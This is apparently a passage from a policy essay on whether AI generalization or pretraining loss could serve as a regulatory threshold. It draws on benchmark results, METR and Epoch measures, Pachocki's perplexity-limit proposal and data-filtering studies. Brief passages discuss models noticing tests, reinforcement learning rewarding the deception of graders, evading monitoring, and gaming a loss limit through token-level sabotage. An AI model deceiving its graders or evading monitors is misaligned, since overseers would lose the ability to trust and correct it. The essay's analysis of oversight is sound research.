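The spring figures come from *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the September ones from ARC Prize, and the December ones from Faisal.

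The two kinds of software differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard kind, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted kind also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit its context window. OpenAI had complained about this difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored puzzlingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's own software.

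Sol's low score on simple games was a poor guide to how it handled new problems in general, since it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Sol lost most of its reasoning after every move in the games, and a person would also do badly under that condition. The standard software is better for comparing companies because it treats their models alike, but a safety rule should probably use the best software available, since an attacker would use it too.

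A regulator or a large AI company could easily afford the test if a rule required it. Astra's best run cost about $26,000 with the standard software and about $19,000 with the adapted software. With the standard software, Astra cost less to run when set to reason harder. At medium effort it scored 38.6%, and the run cost about $48,000 because Astra needed more moves to get through the games.

It is unclear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that nobody can memorize them, but others are public, and practicing on thousands of similar games might teach a model only a routine for exploring small grid games. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is better evidence than the score alone that Astra learned during the test, though it may have practiced this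 way of working too.

The competition also shows that a good puzzle solver can be narrow. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is well above the winning score in the 2025 competition, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The model is a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model and is very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. A law with a threshold just above the 2025 winning score would now cover it.

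### Problems nobody had solved

Testing models on unsolved problems is the best protection against leaked answers, because there are no answers to leak. By the end of 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof of local smoothing in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

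In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

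These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already written, but they don't show what kind of generalization the models used. In OMEGA's terms, a proof could be exploratory if it extends a known argument further than anyone had the patience to take it, compositional if it joins techniques from fields whose specialists rarely read each other's work, or transformative if it introduces an idea that is not in the literature. Lean can verify a proof of any kind, but it can't determine which kind it is. Experts have to trace where the proof's ideas came from, and they may disagree, as mathematicians often do about the originality of human proofs.

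Ruis and colleagues found that models solved simple arithmetic problems by applying methods from their training data to new numbers. A model that proved a famous conjecture might be doing the same on a much larger scale. The proof would still be a great achievement, because most mathematicians make progress by combining known methods. Applying known methods would also be enough to cause some of the harms that safety rules address, since well-known methods can uncover new browser flaws.

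ARC Prize takes a fairly narrow view of the proofs. According to Faisal, it thinks 2026 showed that AI could "exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised". Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test for what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. If the benchmark works, it could help distinguish transformative generalization from the other kinds, but nobody yet knows how current models will score.

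Open problems are also awkward to use as a legal test. Companies usually announce only the problems their models solved, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. A model that proves one conjecture in ten thousand attempts would look the same in a press release as one that proves one in three. Each problem can reliably be used only once, because the published proof may end up in the next model's training data. And when a mathematician works with a model, as with the Riemann hypothesis, a regulator would have to decide how much of the result to credit to the model.

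Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training models. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can automatically reward a model for every correct one and let it practice on an enormous number of problems. When a model proves a new theorem, it has already practiced intensively on problems of that kind, so its success is weaker evidence of how well it would do in subjects where such practice isn't possible.

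### Work that a computer can't grade

The results are less impressive when people judge the work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

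Astra therefore plays unfamiliar games better than most people but fails to match a professional on about four in five freelance projects. The projects may not be unfamiliar, since training data contain plenty of ordinary commercial work. A typical project is probably less novel than an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it is longer, its requirements are vaguer, and one bad flaw can spoil the result. A low score on the index is thus rather weak evidence that a model generalizes poorly, and mainly shows that useful work requires more than handling novelty.

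Models are also weak at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

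With only 92 pairs, even the 60% score is uncertain. It amounts to about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26. The differences between the models may be mostly luck. The gap between the models and the human estimate is less likely to be luck, since 77% would be about 71 correct choices. But experts disagree about which research is promising, so a model that differs from them is not always wrong.

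*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The proofs and the TASTE results fit this description well. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because its best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, which shows that models are improving at some open-ended work, though from a low base.

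The gap matters for a generalization threshold because almost every convenient test of unfamiliar problems has answers that a computer can check. Developers can train for such tasks more easily than for others, so a threshold based on these tests will tend to overstate how well a model handles other kinds of unfamiliar problems. It could still be useful for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked. It would be much less useful for judging whether a model could plan a political manipulation campaign or direct a laboratory.

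### What broader measures assume about unseen tasks

Two widely used measures are meant to summarize a model's ability across many tasks. A regulator might hope to use one of them to predict how a model will do on untested tasks.

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI collects models' scores on many benchmarks and looks for the numbers that best explain them with the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

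C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, a model at 130 should score about 12%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score about 88%.

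A 2025 version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. No model has to take every benchmark, because the formula can estimate a missing score from the others. But it can do this only if other models have taken that benchmark, since D and α can't be estimated otherwise. The index therefore can't predict how a model will do on an entirely new kind of task.

The formula also describes each model with a single number, which misses how uneven real models are across tasks. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini had nearly the same index at their high settings, 144.25 and 144.11, but GPT-5 mini scored 20% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and o3 scored 10%. Models with the same index probably differ most on unfamiliar tasks, since one may owe its score to training on similar benchmarks and another to wider ability.

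The other measure is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a person. METR researcher David Rein explains the method in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR asks people with relevant expertise to do a range of tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model on the tasks and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

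The shortest tasks take people a few seconds, such as guessing which of several files contains a password. The longest that Rein described take up to about ten hours. In one, the model must repair a neural network whose internal representations someone has scrambled. In another, it must find a weakness in a modified version of an old security algorithm. When Rein spoke in September 2025, the best models had a horizon of about two hours, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, from later that year, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes.

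A time horizon doesn't measure how unfamiliar a task is. If building a routine website and breaking a new kind of cipher each took an expert four hours, METR would give them the same length. METR's tasks also come almost entirely from software, cybersecurity and AI research. Rein told AXRP that METR chose these areas because they matter most for the dangers it worries about, and because a program can check the results. Rein accepts that the horizon may overestimate what models can do in areas that developers have neglected, but thinks the developers' training methods might carry over there fairly easily if the methods are general.

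A five-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of METR's five-hour tasks. Extending that result to all five-hour tasks assumes that the model generalizes, which is what a threshold is supposed to measure. METR could test this assumption by calculating separate horizons for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If a model had a horizon of eight hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones, the difference would roughly measure how much it depended on practice.

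Some evidence suggests that progress on unusual tasks has not accelerated as it has on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) studied four measures up to spring 2026: the index, the time horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the first three measures. Models trained to reason step by step made a single large jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For WeirdML V2, a straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration.

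One reading is that training to reason helped models much more with tasks they had practiced than with unfamiliar ones. Epoch AI suggests, more specifically, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under limits like those of WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the pace of progress. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, areas where developers had deliberately tried to improve models.

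The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models can improve quickly at unfamiliar tasks. Scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year, even though the games were meant to be new. Better software for remembering past moves accounts for part of the rise, but Astra scored 62.7% without it. Progress on a particular kind of unfamiliar task may be slow until developers focus on it, and then very fast.

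### Which generalization thresholds models have already passed

Whether current models have passed a generalization threshold depends almost entirely on how a law would define it. The cut-offs below are illustrative, except for the 85% that ARC Prize set for its grand prize.

| Possible threshold | Best result by early December 2026 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Yes |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with adapted software | 100% | Yes |
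| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software | 81.2% | No |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Several solved | Yes |
| Matching professionals on half of freelance projects | 41.3% | No |
| Matching people's estimated 77% on TASTE | 60% | No |
| Inventing a method unlike anything in the training data | No agreed test | Unknown |

If used as regulatory cut-offs, the thresholds that models have passed would cover very different systems. A cut-off of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 would apply to Frieder's compressed open model on four chips, and might bring a small competition team under rules meant for the largest companies. A cut-off based on famous open problems would apply to only a few of the strongest models but take effect very late. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical at hacking in September 2026, a month before its models proved the local smoothing conjecture.

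Scores can also rise too quickly for lawmakers to prepare. If lawmakers had chosen a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, they might reasonably have expected to have years to prepare. Astra passed that level by early September. Models could pass the remaining thresholds just as suddenly, and scores on the Remote Labor Index are already close to the 50% threshold in the table.

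## Could prediction error on unseen text serve as the limit?

Benchmarks make poor long-term limits because models often reach the top of the scale within a year or two, and someone then has to choose a new test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a longer-lasting measure based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He wants AI companies to agree on limits that depend partly on this figure. He also published OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5, although they give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position.

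### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is the base model's average prediction error:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% counts as an error of 0.69, 10% as 2.30, and 99% as 0.01. The average error over the whole text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised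 to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A compression program can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes up one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes up two. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. Any regularity in the text helps with prediction, from spelling to the logic of a computer program. Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from this process, and that other training methods mostly harness it.

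KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the right token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
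| Current models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

The probabilities change by only a few points from row to row. But many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy for any model to predict, so a small change in the average can hide a large improvement on the few hard ones.

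### A limit that waits for better monitoring

Pachocki's rule has a measurement but no cut-off yet. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, which calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

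Pachocki sees urgency mainly because of the mathematical results of 2026. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks that something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring could hardly keep up.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit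 would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but don't say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it improves when developers find more efficient methods. Hooker objected that compute thresholds miss small models that are unusually good for their size. A loss limit would catch at least some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

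Loss also has a timing advantage over tests on unfamiliar problems, because a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop the run before the model reaches the limit.

### Unseen code that resembles the training data

OpenAI keeps a fixed set of files from its own codebase out of training and measures its models' loss on them. These files are not out of distribution in any strong sense, because the models have learned from vast amounts of public code, and OpenAI's programmers presumably use many of the same languages, libraries and habits as other programmers. The loss therefore estimates a model's error on text like its training data, but not how much that error would grow on a different kind of text.

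Some of the code may still require reasoning to predict, such as a new algorithm that a model can't complete by recalling an old one. But the loss averages such passages with thousands of routine lines, so nobody can tell from the average which kind of prediction improved.

A tester could measure generalization better by using less familiar text, such as programs in a language invented after training ended. Suppose a model's loss on ordinary code falls from 0.90 to 0.76, while its loss on the invented language falls only from 2.00 to 1.95, with the same short manual provided both times. Most of the progress would then be on familiar material. If both losses fell by a similar proportion, the case for wider ability would be stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published loss curves only for their own code.

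Pachocki's argument depends more on what has happened when the loss fell than on what the test text contains. Models gained new abilities, including ones nobody had set out to test. He says he doesn't know which abilities will arrive between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. The possibility of untested abilities is also the main reason for wanting a generalization threshold, but this record is weak evidence for a particular cut-off. The published series covers only 13 models from one company, and people matched abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz's post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

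The size of a step from 0.76 to 0.69 is also hard to judge. Some text is impossible to predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name, so loss has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor is 0.60, the step removes 0.07 of the remaining 0.16, or 44% of the error that a better model could avoid. If the floor is 0.30, it removes only 15%. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives it little weight. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that uncertainty about the floor affects when to slow down, and that they already have enough other reasons to slow down now.

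### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The calculation leaves out an unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

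At the new rate, a company with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. Anyone who wants a limit in place before models reach Pachocki's range would therefore have to agree on it very soon, unless progress slows.

The acceleration is surprising because loss usually falls more slowly as compute grows steadily. Each tenfold increase in compute typically removes roughly the same proportion of the avoidable error, so each gains less than the one before. For example, if loss cannot fall below 0.50 and each increase removes a fifth of the loss above that, a model at 0.90 would improve to 0.82 and then to 0.756.

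If AI tools were already speeding up pretraining research, this could be an early sign of the feedback loop that Pachocki and Amodei both worry about. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply its saved-up research and existing computing power to several larger runs close together. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

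Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years while Anthropic's kept falling. A company recovering from a setback would show a sharper change in trend than one that never had a setback. But given the apparent acceleration at Anthropic, the two companies could also share a cause, such as AI help with research.

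The bend could also be partly an artifact, a possibility Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's sped up when OpenAI's loss began improving faster. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed format. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores usually depend on both abilities, while loss reflects only the first. A mediocre predictor that makes good use of 100,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore beat a better predictor that runs out of useful things to try after 5,000.

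Loss and the indices had already diverged once, in the opposite direction. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models drove the change. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in those years, and Mowshowitz observes that it was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A regulator would have needed the indices to notice the change in 2024 and loss to notice the change in 2026.

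### The gains from reinforcement learning

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the number through their choice of training setup and test format, and a limit could push development toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

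Kaplan compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Similarly, oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

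GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a loss limit because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's scale. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. If Anthropic's scale works like Epoch AI's, then on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, GPT-4.5 should score about 35% and o3 about 86%.

Loss still matters. OpenAI trained o3 to reason step by step and never gave GPT-4.5 the same training, so the comparison mostly measures the value of that training. Between two models with equally good reinforcement learning, the one with the lower loss would probably still be stronger. But the comparison also shows that a fixed loss limit becomes weaker over time. A base model with a loss of 0.90 supported an ordinary chatbot in early 2024 and one of the best reasoning models a year later. Better reinforcement learning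 may produce even stronger models from the same base, much as better methods have produced stronger models from a fixed amount of compute.

Pachocki acknowledges this blind spot, along with the unknown floor, the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of any direct link to particular tasks. His phrase "other measurements" leaves room for a remedy, but he doesn't specify the measurements, which would be the only part of the limit that could stop a model like o3. Kaplan suggests several indicators, covering a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

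Kaplan's worry about incentives is plausible too. If companies could no longer improve their base models, they would have more reason to put their computing power into reinforcement learning. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for results, which it may get in ways its developers did not want, such as by deceiving whoever grades its work. Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

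### Different tokens, different losses

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict because each contains less information. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a fixed limit on loss than equally good models from OpenAI.

Dividing by the length of the tokens removes this effect:

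bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss into bits. A byte is about one character of ordinary English or computer code. Suppose that two companies test their models on the same file:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.316 |

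Company B has the lower loss but the worse model. Its model would compress a million bytes of code to about 39,500 bytes, and Company A's to about 36,100. A loss limit of 0.75 per token would stop Company B and let Company A continue. Company B's model would need a loss of 0.64 per token to compress as well as Company A's.

The same problem may affect comparisons within OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the later acceleration smaller.

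Davidmanheim reports that Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly answered the tokenizer objection by saying that nobody was making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is not hard. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that it is unfair to make other companies explain why a supposedly common rule needs adjusting.

The conversion works only if both companies use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A shared test would solve this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build one fairly easily. The third party would also have to standardize the test format, including how much text the model gets before each prediction, because more context usually lowers the loss.

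### Raising the loss on purpose

To keep its model's loss above the limit, a company has to make the model look worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be highly capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, which auditors would notice at once.

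A milder version alters the model's predictions for only a few tokens. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a company has a model with a true loss of 0.65. The company trains the model to give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, which makes the loss on each of those tokens 13.8. The average becomes 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 13.8, or 0.78, and the model seems to be well within the limit. An auditor could catch this by checking the loss on each token, or by briefly training the model to see whether the hidden ability returns.

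Changes that could have a legitimate purpose are harder to police. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, switches to an unusual tokenizer, or adds data that happens to make ordinary prediction worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise perplexity with only trivial damage to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but considers loss harder to game than most of the alternatives.

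Test text leaking into the training data is a smaller worry because it would make a model reach the limit early, as with METR's tripwires. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the text out.

### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A limit on the loss of finished models doesn't stop companies from discovering better ways to train them. If training methods became twice as efficient every six months, a company that spent a year at the limit could get four times as much from the same computing power in its next run as soon as the limit rose. The company could also break the agreement and use the better methods, or someone could steal them. Stein-Perlman gives these risks as a reason to restrict AI research itself, and prefers caps on computing power or delays in deployment.

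Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and say that almost every proposal for slowing AI has one. Companies that move computing power from research to other uses, for example, can move it back. They expect Pachocki's limit to produce somewhat less overhang than a cap on overall ability, because reinforcement learning could continue. They also argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained, and that a limit that companies lift gradually may never release the overhang all at once. They would favor the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

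The milestone is as hard to define as the limit. Stein-Perlman argues that even when resuming is safe, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, or is likely to find out soon. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could mean a method that catches 99% of deliberate tests, or any method at all. Companies under commercial pressure would have a reason to accept the weaker meaning.

A company can also slow pretraining without any agreed number. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. But Anthropic alone decides when that work is good enough, and its competitors don't have to wait.

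Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal, even in its simplest form, would do more good than harm, because companies could amend a weak standard more easily than agree on an initial one. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge whether companies comply, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

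## Does generalization track danger better than compute or benchmark scores?

A limit on prediction error, compute or any other quantity is useful only insofar as that quantity predicts harm. A generalization threshold would be worth adding if it caught dangerous models that compute thresholds and capability tests miss, or caught them sooner. There are good arguments that it would, but each faces a serious objection, and in some cases the objection is stronger.

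### Abilities that nobody listed

The main argument for a generalization threshold is that a model good at unfamiliar problems may have dangerous abilities that no capability test covers. But a general score doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, for instance, didn't indicate that it was Critical at hacking but not at biology.

How much this matters depends on the duty. A general trigger works fairly well for duties a developer can carry out without knowing what the danger is, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, monitoring how people use it and paying outside experts to look for unlisted abilities.

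A generalization test would also raise many false alarms. Suppose that one in ten new frontier models has a serious ability that no other test covers, and that the generalization test flags 80% of those models and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 models, it would flag 8 with such an ability and 27 without one. A flagged model would then have a 23% chance of a hidden ability, compared with 3% for an unflagged one. That difference would easily justify a month of extra testing but hardly a ban, because 27 of the 35 flagged models would have no such ability.

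Compute and capability indices are also general measures, and a regulator could use them in the same way. Generalization is a better trigger for stricter requirements only if it predicts unlisted abilities more accurately than they do.

### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This works only if the model can't reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining data, and models that generalize widely seem the most likely to reconstruct them. If so, developers who rely on filtering would need stronger safeguards as their models generalized better.

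In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two items from a list of terms associated with biological threats, which caught about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder one, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

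The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, although guessing among the four options should score 25%. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added version, and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

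The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of similar text, and the resistance lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as in models with earlier kinds of protection.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A second technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. No defense they tested withstood both retraining and supplied text. They point out that an attacker who can find the right text might not need the model much, though the model may be more useful if the text is hard to understand.

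Answering from a supplied abstract is much easier than deducing the facts without one. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested deduction directly with harmless facts. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the approximate distance or direction from a coded city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single statement gave the coded city's real name or enough information to locate it.

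When Treutlein and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to name the cities, the models were right 56% of the time on average. The models also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighboring countries. They couldn't write out their reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the distances. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, so the fine-tuned version had probably worked out the locations during training.

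In another task, the models were trained on individual coin flips and had to infer each coin's bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues used the probabilities each model gave to identify the coin it had trained on, and were right in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

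These results fall far short of reconstructing a weapon. The training data consisted entirely of relevant hints, whereas in ordinary data, hints about a withheld fact would be scattered among trillions of irrelevant words. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to combine hints this way in a context that mattered for safety. But models have improved greatly since then, and those that can reason at length in writing have an easier way to combine hints than the one tested in the experiment.

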